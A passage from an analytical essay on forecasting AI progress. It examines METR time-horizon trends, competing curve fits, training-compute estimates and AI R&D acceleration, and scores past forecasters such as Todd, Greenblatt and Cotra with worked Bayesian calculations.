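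The new figures aren't directly comparable with the old ones. Going from 12 hours in February 2026 to 27 hours in November would imply a doubling time of about eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. But the 12-hour figure was noisy and came from a suite that Opus 4.6 had nearly exhausted. Starting from 5.3 hours, the bottom of its interval, gives about four months. Changing the tasks also changes what the horizon measures, as METR (2026) acknowledged when it revised the suite in January. Finding out whether growth has changed requires comparing systems on the same tasks.

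### Four curves through the same points

Even if METR had measured every horizon perfectly, forecasters would have to choose a curve, and past data do little to narrow the choice. An independent Bayesian reanalysis of METR's results up to December 2025 fitted four curves: an exponential, two that grow faster than exponentially, and one that levels off. All four predicted success on individual tasks equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067.

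The curves gave different dates for when AI systems would reach a horizon of 125 years, a threshold from a well-known forecast of when AI could take over coding. Using the 80% horizon for a randomly chosen task of a given length, an equal mixture of the two faster-than-exponential curves gave an average date of about April 2031. The exponential curve gave a date roughly 1.7 years later, and the curve that levels off almost never reached the threshold. Changing the definition of 80% success to use tasks of average difficulty for their length moved the mixture's date forward to about June 2030.

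The equal scores are not very surprising. The analysis scored each curve on task attempts by systems whose other results were already in its data, and it allowed each system's ability to depart from the trend, so the choice of curve had little effect on the score. A fairer test is how well each curve predicts the results of systems that nobody has built yet.

A METR researcher replied that data going back to 2019 should help, because the exponential and a power law growing slightly faster than exponentially would fit the early systems best. When the analyst added those systems, the four scores moved even closer together, and all the smooth curves fit poorly around a visible bend in the data.

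A line with a bend describes the history more simply. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months) and about tenfold since (every 3.6 months). It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a system practises on problems that a computer can mark, and predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once such training takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. METR's November estimate is still almost exactly tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not begun by then.

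Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, also found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found none on a fourth, but it had only about a year of earlier data for that measure, too little to detect an acceleration reliably. The pattern fits the reinforcement-learning explanation, because computers can check answers in both fields. That explanation also gives a forecaster a reason to believe in a shift without relying on the last few data points. Ada might have made that argument in 2024. Someone who just drew a steeper line through three new systems would have made the same forecast with less justification.

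The next calculation starts from 27 hours in November 2026. It uses METR's figure of 167 working hours per month, so 125 years is about 250,000 hours.

| Assumption | Horizon after one year | After two years | Reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours | July 2034 |
| Doubles every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | October 2030 |
| First doubling takes 3.6 months, each later one 10% less | 390 hours | 37,000 hours | February 2029 |

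The last two rows differ by a factor of 1.4 after one year, which is less than the usual error in a single horizon, and by a factor of almost 14 after two years. METR has noted that one such setting, for how the difficulty of successive doublings changes, can move a prominent forecast of automated coding from 2028 to 2050. The series doesn't yet determine this setting, so forecasters have to choose it largely from their beliefs about how AI research works.

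### A ceiling at about three hours

Dev mistook the start of a logistic curve for exponential growth. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argue in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's readers may be making the same mistake. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems and found that its steepest point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

Ge and colleagues measured fit by the average squared error in the horizon, in minutes. It was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. This measure gives almost all the weight to the newest systems. Missing a 150-minute horizon by 20% adds 900 to the sum of squared errors, whereas overestimating GPT-2's two-second horizon tenfold adds less than 0.1. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count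 equally, so the comparison favours the sigmoid. Ge and colleagues say the two curves aren't directly comparable for this reason.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a richer model, in which a system's ability is the product of its basic ability and its skill at step-by-step reasoning. Each follows its own sigmoid. When one technology slows down, the next can keep the total growing almost exponentially, but only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. With six parameters for the growth curves and 15 systems, the model had an average squared error of 204. They concede that its advantage over METR's two-parameter curve isn't a rigorous result.

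The single sigmoid implies a specific ceiling, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. METR had estimated time horizons of about 1.5 hours for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, and about 2.3 hours for GPT-5, from that August. The curve was therefore at roughly 1.7 hours at its steepest point in early June, which puts its ceiling at a little over three hours.

When the paper appeared in February 2026, Opus 4.5's estimate of 4 hours 49 minutes was already above that ceiling, although its interval extended well below the ceiling. Opus 4.6's entire interval was above it, and by November the best public systems had reached up to 27 hours. The prediction was too low by a factor of about eight, which is more than noise or new tasks can explain.

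The two-part model has held up for longer. It puts the steepest point for reasoning at 6 June 2026. At its steepest point, a sigmoid's percentage growth rate has fallen to half its initial value, so horizons should have been doubling more slowly by the second half of 2026. METR found no sign of this. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of one sigmoid is evidence against the ceiling it predicted, but it is little evidence against a later ceiling, such as one at 1,000 hours, just as Dev's first six months of data could not show where his service would stop growing.

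### Is a longer task a harder one?

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with 228 tasks and 26 systems. They replaced the straight line between log human time and difficulty with a spline (a curve made of smoothly joined pieces) that could bend but never fall. On task families left out of the fit, the spline predicted results better than the straight line by all 12 of their measures.

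The fitted curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for an AI system than a two-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth while horizons were in that range may have reflected METR's choice of tasks. A forecaster who extrapolated that growth would have been misled by the task-length scale, even with perfect measurements and the right kind of curve.

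Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted the systems' estimated ability without converting it to human time, the rescaled result was almost identical to METR's chart. But they warn that the relationship could flatten or steepen again for tasks longer than current ones.

The time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. On a set of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found that a job's price, which ought to reflect the hours involved, did not predict whether its systems succeeded.

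### The argument over work inside AI companies

In November 2026 the dispute extended to tasks from AI companies' own work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared 80% horizons on such tasks, from an OpenAI post about research acceleration and Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with estimates based on METR's chart. For the same systems, the METR-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best system available on 1 September, the METR-based horizon was 26.7 hours. That was 133 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's tasks and 177 times as long as the one on Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

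Naam derived the METR-based figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than from direct measurements. The index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* explains. Converting an index score into hours requires a formula, and any error in that formula carries over to the ratio.

An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that fail for reasons unrelated to length. If 15% of a company's tasks are impossible because of a missing file or an unclear request, a system with Opus 4.6's fitted curve has to succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. Its 80% horizon falls from 70 minutes to 7 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only from 12 hours to 6.6 hours. A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore explain a tenfold gap, but not a gap of 33-fold or more. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

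This gap matters a great deal for judging what AI can do today, but it affects a growth forecast only if it changes. If in-company horizons were always one thirty-third of METR's, they would double just as often and reach any given length about five doublings later, or 18 months at the current pace.

Naam says the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would grow by a factor of only about 2.2 in four months, and noise in the two measurements could hide that much growth. The mix of work may also have changed, since people tend to give a better system harder assignments. A year or two of results on a fixed set of in-company tasks would be far more informative.

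### A jump or a steeper slope

The Epoch Capabilities Index has a different weakness. Its units have no meaning outside the index, so we can say that progress has doubled in speed only if we assume that a point near the top of the scale represents as much progress as a point lower down.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding, from a recent assessment, that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the acceleration.

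*dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) draws other lines through the points on the same chart. One that fits quite well jumps once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos systems, and then rises 1.63 times as steeply as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but not against a jump followed by a steeper slope. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds a fixed amount to every later value, while a steeper slope adds an amount that grows each year. With only a few systems since the change, the two are hard to separate.

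Outsiders can't settle the question with the published evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's staff may have sound reasons for their estimate that nobody else can check, so someone who judged the estimate only by the public chart could easily mistake a response to better information for overreaction.

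### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a company uses to train an AI system. Unlike a time horizon, it is a simple count that the company knows almost exactly. Outsiders usually infer it from the size of the system, the amount of training data, or the number of chips and how long they ran.

OpenAI's 2018 post *AI and Compute* reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which is more than elevenfold growth a year. Researchers at Epoch AI later used a much larger collection of systems. They estimated in 2022 that compute had doubled about every six months since 2010, and in 2024 that it had grown by a factor of four to five a year. Over seven years, compute would grow about 27 million times at OpenAI's rate and about 37,000 times at 4.5 times a year.

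A forecaster in 2018 already had reason to doubt that OpenAI's compute trend would last. If chips gave twice as much computing for the same money every two years, spending on the largest run had to grow about eightfold a year to keep up with the trend. At that rate, it would rise from $1 million to more than $30 billion in five years. OpenAI noted that cost would eventually limit the trend. Someone who extended it for a decade anyway was ignoring information from outside the series, which is better evidence of poor reasoning than the size of the eventual error.

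The estimates may also be wrong. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude systems had typically been too high. Most Claude systems released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

If outsiders overestimate every system's compute by the same factor, their estimate of the growth rate is still correct. If companies disclose less each year and the overestimates grow, the trend will look too steep. Suppose true compute grows fourfold a year, and public estimates are correct at first but three times too high after three years. Compute will then appear to grow 5.8 times a year. A forecaster who extends that trend has weighted the published estimates properly, but the estimates are wrong.

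Kaplan's statement also affects forecasts that use compute to predict capability. If Claude systems reached their present level with less compute than people thought, better methods must have contributed more. Kaplan says better methods account for most of the recent gains, although compute remains important for research. A forecaster who credited most of the gains to compute would expect too sharp a slowdown if companies stopped making training runs larger.

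### Building a benchmark forecaster

Researchers can build a statistical forecaster that uses only the information available at the time, as a substitute for a perfectly rational person whose predictions about AI they can't observe. They can then compare people's actual predictions with the forecaster's without knowing how things turned out.

1. Choose a past date and collect the figures as people saw them then. METR's correction of March 2026, for example, lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%, so today's figures won't do.
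2. List the rival curves, such as a steady exponential, an exponential with a bend, a faster-than-exponential curve and a sigmoid. Fit each one only to systems released before an earlier date, have it predict the next system's horizon as a range of probabilities, then add that system and repeat.
3. Update the curves' starting weights by Bayes' rule, using the probabilities each curve gave to the results that occurred.
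4. Average the curves' forecasts for later dates using these weights, and compare the average with what happened.

Each curve has to be tested on systems that weren't used to fit it. Scoring the curves on tens of thousands of task attempts by known systems would make small differences seem decisive, because repeated attempts at the same task are not independent evidence. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if attempts were independent. In the four-curve analysis, the scores differed by up to about 6 points on a natural-log scale. Taken literally, a 6-point difference means odds of about 400 to 1 between curves that the analyst considered equally good.

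A small example of the method starts from 20 November 2025, when the newest system on METR's chart was OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a time horizon of about 2.7 hours. Three curves get equal starting weights, and we assume that a one-year forecast has a standard deviation of one doubling, so about two-thirds of results fall within a factor of 2 of the prediction. That spread allows for errors in both measurements and some variation in growth.

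| Curve | Forecast for November 2026 | Weight before | Weight after a result of 27 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 8.9 hours | 33% | 22% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 21.6 hours | 33% | 77% |
| Sigmoid with a ceiling just above 3 hours | 3.3 hours | 33% | 1% |

The combined forecast had a midpoint of about 9 hours and gave a 14% chance to 27 hours or more. A person who predicted 9 hours in November 2025 was therefore too low by a factor of three, but a forecaster who weighted these curves equally and made no mistakes would have been just as far off. The error alone is no evidence that this person clung to the old trend. Someone who predicted 27 hours may have had better information, a higher starting weight on fast growth, or a tendency to overreact that happened to produce the right answer.

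The weights are also sensitive to the assumptions. If the standard deviation were two doublings, the sigmoid would keep a weight of 16%. If METR's new tasks had doubled the measured horizon, so that the comparable figure was 13.5 hours, the two exponentials would have nearly equal weights of 47% and 45%. The outsider should therefore publish the weights under several assumptions and, where possible, compare systems on an unchanged set of tasks.

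### What a few dozen systems can settle

One year of data can be enough to distinguish growth rates that are far apart. If METR tests eight leading systems, evenly spaced over a year, and their results scatter around the trend by half a doubling, the standard error of the growth rate is about 0.6 doublings a year. Tenfold annual growth is 3.3 doublings a year and threefold is 1.6, so the two rates are almost three standard errors apart.

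The same year of data isn't enough to tell whether each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, because by the end of the year that curve is only half a doubling away from one with a constant doubling time. It isn't enough to locate a distant ceiling either. In practice the evidence is weaker than the number of systems suggests, because METR tests them all on the same tasks and a few companies build most of them with similar methods. An unusual group of tasks or a new training technique can therefore shift several data points together.

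A benchmark can help in judging people if many of them answered the same question on the same date. If their forecasts cluster around the benchmark, careful people with the same data would be expected to share any error. If one person's forecast is far from it, the outsider should ask which curve that person had in mind and what they knew that METR's chart didn't include. If they had no other information and can't name a starting weight that would justify the gap, extrapolation bias becomes the better explanation, though careless arithmetic would explain it just as well if they have made only one such forecast.

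## The records of people who forecast AI progress

Several groups have scored forecasts of AI progress against what happened, and most of the forecasts were too low. A run of errors in one direction may come from slow learning rather than the bias economists often suspect. Forecasts of Treasury bill rates also erred in one direction for decades, and slow learning could explain much of that.

### Who was too low

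In the broadest review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd went through 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, were among those who underestimated progress most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months.

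Many of Todd's numbers come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which he joined in August 2025. The panel has more than 330 experts and 60 superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
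| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

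Todd's forecasts on the first two questions were well above most other people's but still far too low. He did better on the time horizon, predicting 6 hours. His revenue forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

An earlier tournament had a similar result. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity, and included some short-range questions about technology. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 questions to resolve. On four of them, about AI benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists had given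 them 24.6%.

### Who was too high, or about right

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems automating AI research during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July 2026. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

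The 65% figure comes from averaging predictions within categories first. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model behind the scenario, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error. The scenario is also hard to score as a forecast because, as Todd points out, *AI 2027* described the course of events its authors thought most likely, which was faster than their median expectation.

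Another group's forecasts were close to the actual outcomes on most benchmarks. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest asked 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, to forecast AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the results.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
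| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity problems) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Much of the revenue miss, which looks like clear underreaction to fast growth, came from an outdated starting figure. The survey form put current revenue at $4.7 billion, using a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, but by the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure on the form, and the same multiple of the correct figure would have been about $22 billion. The old figure therefore accounts for almost half the miss on a logarithmic scale, and that part doesn't reflect poor judgement by forecasters who trusted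 the form.

### Too much damping, or a sensible prior

The low forecasts have two plausible explanations. Forecasters may have damped the recent trend out of habit, whatever the evidence for it. Or they may have had good reason to expect slower growth, since fast trends often fade, and may have needed more data to change their minds.

Todd's account of his own forecasts shows both rational learning and bias. In early 2025, he says, it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would continue or return to the older trend, and he often put his forecasts halfway between, as would someone who gave the two trends equal odds. Todd says he had corrected this by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate, which is how a rational learner should behave. But he also describes an error that no prior about AI would justify. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to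 4% on a benchmark can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. People make a similar mistake when they extrapolate exponential growth by adding the latest increase.

The FrontierMath forecasts are good evidence that priors mattered. Respondents to the AI Digest's survey expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Todd, forecasting about half a year later and with more data, expected only 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected less. If the two questions counted the same scores, a delay in getting data can't explain why the later forecasts were too low. Half the respondents to the earlier survey thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so they started out thinking fast progress was much more likely.

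LEAP members also disagree widely. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) divide the variation in experts' forecasts into the uncertainty each expert states and the disagreement between experts, and find that each accounts for about half. Experts who disagree this much after reading the same published benchmark scores probably have different models or priors, though some may know about unreleased systems. A panel's median is therefore a poor summary of its members' beliefs, since an outcome far above it may have been well within many members' ranges.

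Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too optimistic about green technology, which a general habit of expecting too little change can't explain. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually removed.

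Partial adjustment, a habit people show in the laboratory, could instead explain these errors. Forecasters who expected moderate progress in every technology would predict too much progress in hydrogen and too little in AI. Sensible people with separate beliefs about each technology could make the same errors if they were wrong about both. Distinguishing these explanations would require the same people's forecasts for dozens of technologies, fast and slow, to see whether the forecasts vary less than the outcomes do.

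In that tournament, neither the typical superforecaster nor the typical specialist beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. This is mild evidence against adjusting trends by judgement. But many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and both algorithms do well on those.

### One acceleration, many misses

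Ten forecasts that were all too low would be overwhelming evidence of bias if their errors were unrelated, but several of the errors had a common cause. AI systems got better at programming and mathematics faster than most people expected, which raised scores on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and METR's tasks. This faster progress probably raised revenue too, since companies pay for systems that can program.

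A single new system can make many forecasts too low. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that OpenAI's o3, announced in December 2024, scored 24% on FrontierMath. Before the announcement, the median forecaster had expected a lower score than that even by the end of 2025.

The 2022 tournament shows how much this matters when comparing groups. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the four AI results that occurred.

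| Result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| All four, if they were unrelated | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 500 |
| All four, if one cause drove them all | up to 2.3% | up to 8.6% |

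If the four results were unrelated, we should multiply their probabilities, and the results then favor the specialists' view of AI over the superforecasters' by 65 to 1. If faster progress in language models was bound to produce all four together, the probability of all four could be as high as the smallest single probability, and the ratio falls to less than 4 to 1. The right ratio is somewhere in between, probably closer to the second, because similar language models produced all four results.

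Adding questions helps less than one would expect. Suppose the errors on any two AI questions have a correlation of r. The average error on n questions then contains as much information about a general tendency as

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

unrelated errors would. If r is 0.6, ten questions are worth 1.6 unrelated ones and a hundred are worth 1.7. Adding people doesn't solve the problem either. Todd cites a survey from December 2024 in which more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The researchers had all read much the same papers, so this is closer to one large miss than to a thousand.

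### Choosing the questions afterwards

A median date of 2054 can still allow some chance of 2026. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance over three decades would be a little over 2% a year. The median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, which on the same assumption is about 6% a year. Todd himself gave a 7% chance by the end of 2027. All these people were surprised, but events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, and writers looking back naturally pick out the ones that did.

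Scoring only the milestones that have already happened distorts a forecaster's record, even if nobody means it to. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated milestones a 10% chance of happening by October 2026 and a 50% chance by 2030, and these probabilities are exactly right. By October 2026, about ten milestones will have happened, all of them years before the forecaster's median date. A reviewer who scores only those milestones will find about ten errors, all from expecting progress to be slower than it was. The forecasts for the other 90 can't yet be counted as too optimistic, because their median date hasn't arrived.

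Scoring questions before they close has a similar effect. In October 2026, Todd could say that an end-of-year forecast was too low if the outcome had already passed it, but he couldn't say that one was too high, because two months remained. This matters for a count of how many forecasts missed in each direction, but not much for FrontierMath, where the score was nearly three times his forecast.

A list written in advance avoids the first problem. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, named five tasks she gave AI about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and five harder ones she gave about a 20% chance. If her probabilities were right, five of the ten should be possible by then. Her August review, *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), covers all ten, including the failures.

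By then AI systems had finished two Pokémon games and got full marks at the Mathematical Olympiad. They could probably make a simple two-hour visual novel. They had proved results worthy of a top mathematics journal, which Cotra had put among the 20% tasks, although people disputed whether the systems could write the paper. They were far from being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests. Two tasks were clearly done and two more arguably were, with more than four months left.

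Cotra judges that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had expected. The count alone is too small to confirm this, since a well-calibrated forecaster might also see four out of ten by mid-August. She adds that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks also tend to be easier for AI. A list fixed in advance can therefore still favour tasks that AI completes sooner than expected.

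### Greenblatt's change of mind

Forecasters who explain each revision leave better evidence than those who only publish numbers. In August 2025, just after OpenAI released GPT-5, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explained in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* why he had come to expect slower progress.

Greenblatt put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days so far in 2025. He thought the 2025 figure might come from a single jump when o3 appeared, with growth since then closer to the old rate. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years. He also lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%.

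The slowdown after o3 was by itself very weak evidence that time horizons were doubling every seven months rather than every four. METR estimated o3's time horizon at about 1.5 hours in April 2025 and GPT-5's at about 2.3 hours in August, an increase of 0.6 doublings. A seven-month doubling time predicts 0.5 doublings over that period, and a four-month doubling time predicts 0.9. If each result scatters around the trend by half a doubling, these data favour the slower trend by only 1.1 to 1.

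But Greenblatt had better reasons than the slowdown. At the start of 2025 he had thought companies might make very fast progress by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, and that horizons might reach 8 hours by the summer. GPT-5 fell 1.8 doublings short of that. Even if the noise were a whole doubling, this result would be about a fifth as probable under the fast scenario as under one that predicted 2.3 hours.

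A revision the size of his can be reasonable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose he had given the fast scenario a 20% chance, with a 70% chance of full automation by 2029 if it was true and a 14% chance otherwise. His overall probability of full automation by 2029 would have been 25%. Evidence five times as likely if the fast scenario was false as if it was true would lower that scenario's probability to about 5% and the overall probability to 17%, close to the 15% he chose.

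Greenblatt expected horizons to double every 170 days, which turned out to be too slow. At that rate, they would have reached 4.8 hours when Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, below the low end of METR's interval for that system. He had also calculated that horizons would need to double every 96 days for AI to reach 80% reliability on month-long tasks by the start of 2028, and he gave this milestone about a 25% chance. METR's latest doubling time, about 110 days, is much closer to 96 days than to 170.

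In 2026 Greenblatt reversed course. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the probability of full automation by the end of 2028, the same date as before, at a bit below 30%. A Bayesian's probabilities often reverse direction, and these movements are small, so the fall from 25% to 15% and the later rise to almost 30% need not mean that he was chasing the news. Greenblatt says that his guesses are "pretty reflectively unstable", meaning that he might give a different number if he thought about it again, so some of the movement is probably noise in his judgement.

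### Cotra's 24 hours

Cotra's time-horizon forecast is the best one to diagnose in detail, because she gave a median, a range and her reasons, then revised it seven weeks later. On 14 January 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

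She was weighing two trends. If horizons doubled every seven months, as they had since 2019, they would grow by 12/7 = 1.71 doublings in a year, to about 16 hours. If they doubled every four months, roughly the rate since 2024, they would grow by 3 doublings, to 40 hours. Her 24 hours is 2.26 doublings above 5. If we read her median as a weighted average of the two trends on a logarithmic scale, the weight on the faster one is

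(2.26 − 1.71) / (3 − 1.71) = 43%.

Opus 4.6 came out 2.5 months after Opus 4.5. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.64 doublings. A 95% interval of a bell curve spans 3.92 standard deviations, so the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.93 doublings. The likelihoods below are relative to that of a trend that predicted exactly 12 hours.

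| Trend | Weight before | Prediction for Opus 4.6 | Likelihood of 12 hours | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 7 months | 57% | 6.4 hours | 0.62 | 51% |
| Doubles every 4 months | 43% | 7.7 hours | 0.79 | 49% |

The new result was well above both predictions, but the predictions were close together and the measurement was very noisy. The likelihood ratio is only 1.27, which raises the weight on the faster trend from 43% to 49%.

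This calculation treats the 5 hours for Opus 4.5 as exact, although METR's interval for it was also wide. It treats the noise as symmetric, although the interval for Opus 4.6 stretches much further up than down. It also leaves out that METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, and that its first estimate for Opus 4.6 was 14.5 hours, before it corrected a modelling error. Apart from the size of the noise, none of this changes the answer much.

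| Assumption | Weight on the 4-month trend afterwards |
|---|---|
| As above | 49% |
| Opus 4.5's horizon is uncertain too, with unrelated errors | 46% |
| Opus 4.5 has 5 hours 20 minutes, its result on the newer tasks | 48% |
| METR's first estimate of 14.5 hours, with the same noise | 51% |
| Noise taken from the lower half of the interval only | 57% |
| Noise half as large | 66% |

The forecast also depends on where the horizon stood in February. If the surprise was all noise, the new weights raise the end-of-year forecast only from 24 hours to about 25. If the horizon really had reached 12 hours in February, the same weights give about 52 hours. In her March post, Cotra guessed that horizons on METR's kind of software task would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if METR could measure them.

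No weighting of the two trends gives Cotra's new guess of 100 hours. Even someone certain of the faster trend, and certain that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, would expect only 78. Her guess is close to the 102 hours one gets by accepting the latest estimate of 12 hours and extending only the most recent year's trend, a doubling every 3.5 months during 2025. Cotra says she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally.

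The revision also looks large compared with Cotra's January range. If her uncertainty followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a range from 15 to 40 hours between the 20th and 80th percentiles implies a standard deviation of 0.84 doublings. A Bayesian's squared revisions over the year should then add up to 0.84², or 0.71, on average. Cotra moved from 24 to 100 hours in seven weeks, a revision of 2.06 doublings. Squared, that is 4.2, six times the average total for the whole year. A Bayesian with her January range would have less than a 2% chance of revising so far.

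Either Cotra's March revision was too big or her January range was too narrow, and she thinks the January range was the mistake. She recalls starting from a rule of thumb of "two doublings a year", which gave 20 hours, and raising the result a little because recent growth might be faster. She took the faster trend seriously but didn't calculate what it implied, and she mostly left out the still faster pace of 2025 because it wasn't on her mind. She also counted growth from the start of January instead of from November, when Opus 4.5 came out. Counting from November, her estimate of 24 hours implies a weight of only about 27% on the four-month trend.

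This is the clearest sign of bias in her record, and it suggests underreaction. She had the relevant figures and didn't use them, much as participants in the laboratory neglected older values that were still on their screens. The 43% was never a considered prior, so it doesn't justify the forecast. However, she gave this account after the surprise, when a higher forecast seemed obvious. If growth had slowed, her rule of thumb might have seemed prudent.

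### What would justify the March revision

Whether Cotra's March revision looks reasonable depends on which trends we include. Suppose she had also given a 10% chance in January to doubling every two months, and divided the other 90% between the two original trends in the same proportions as before. The two-month trend implies almost exactly 12 hours for Opus 4.6. With METR's wide interval, its probability rises only from 10% to 14%. If the noise were half as large, it would rise to 31%. Starting from 12 hours, the average forecast for the end of the year would then be about 115 hours, and Cotra's revision would look about right.

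Halving the noise takes as much evidence as three more independent estimates that are as good as METR's and agree with it. Cotra also knew that Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once, and four of them every time. But METR had already used those results to arrive at 12 hours, so counting them again would be a mistake.

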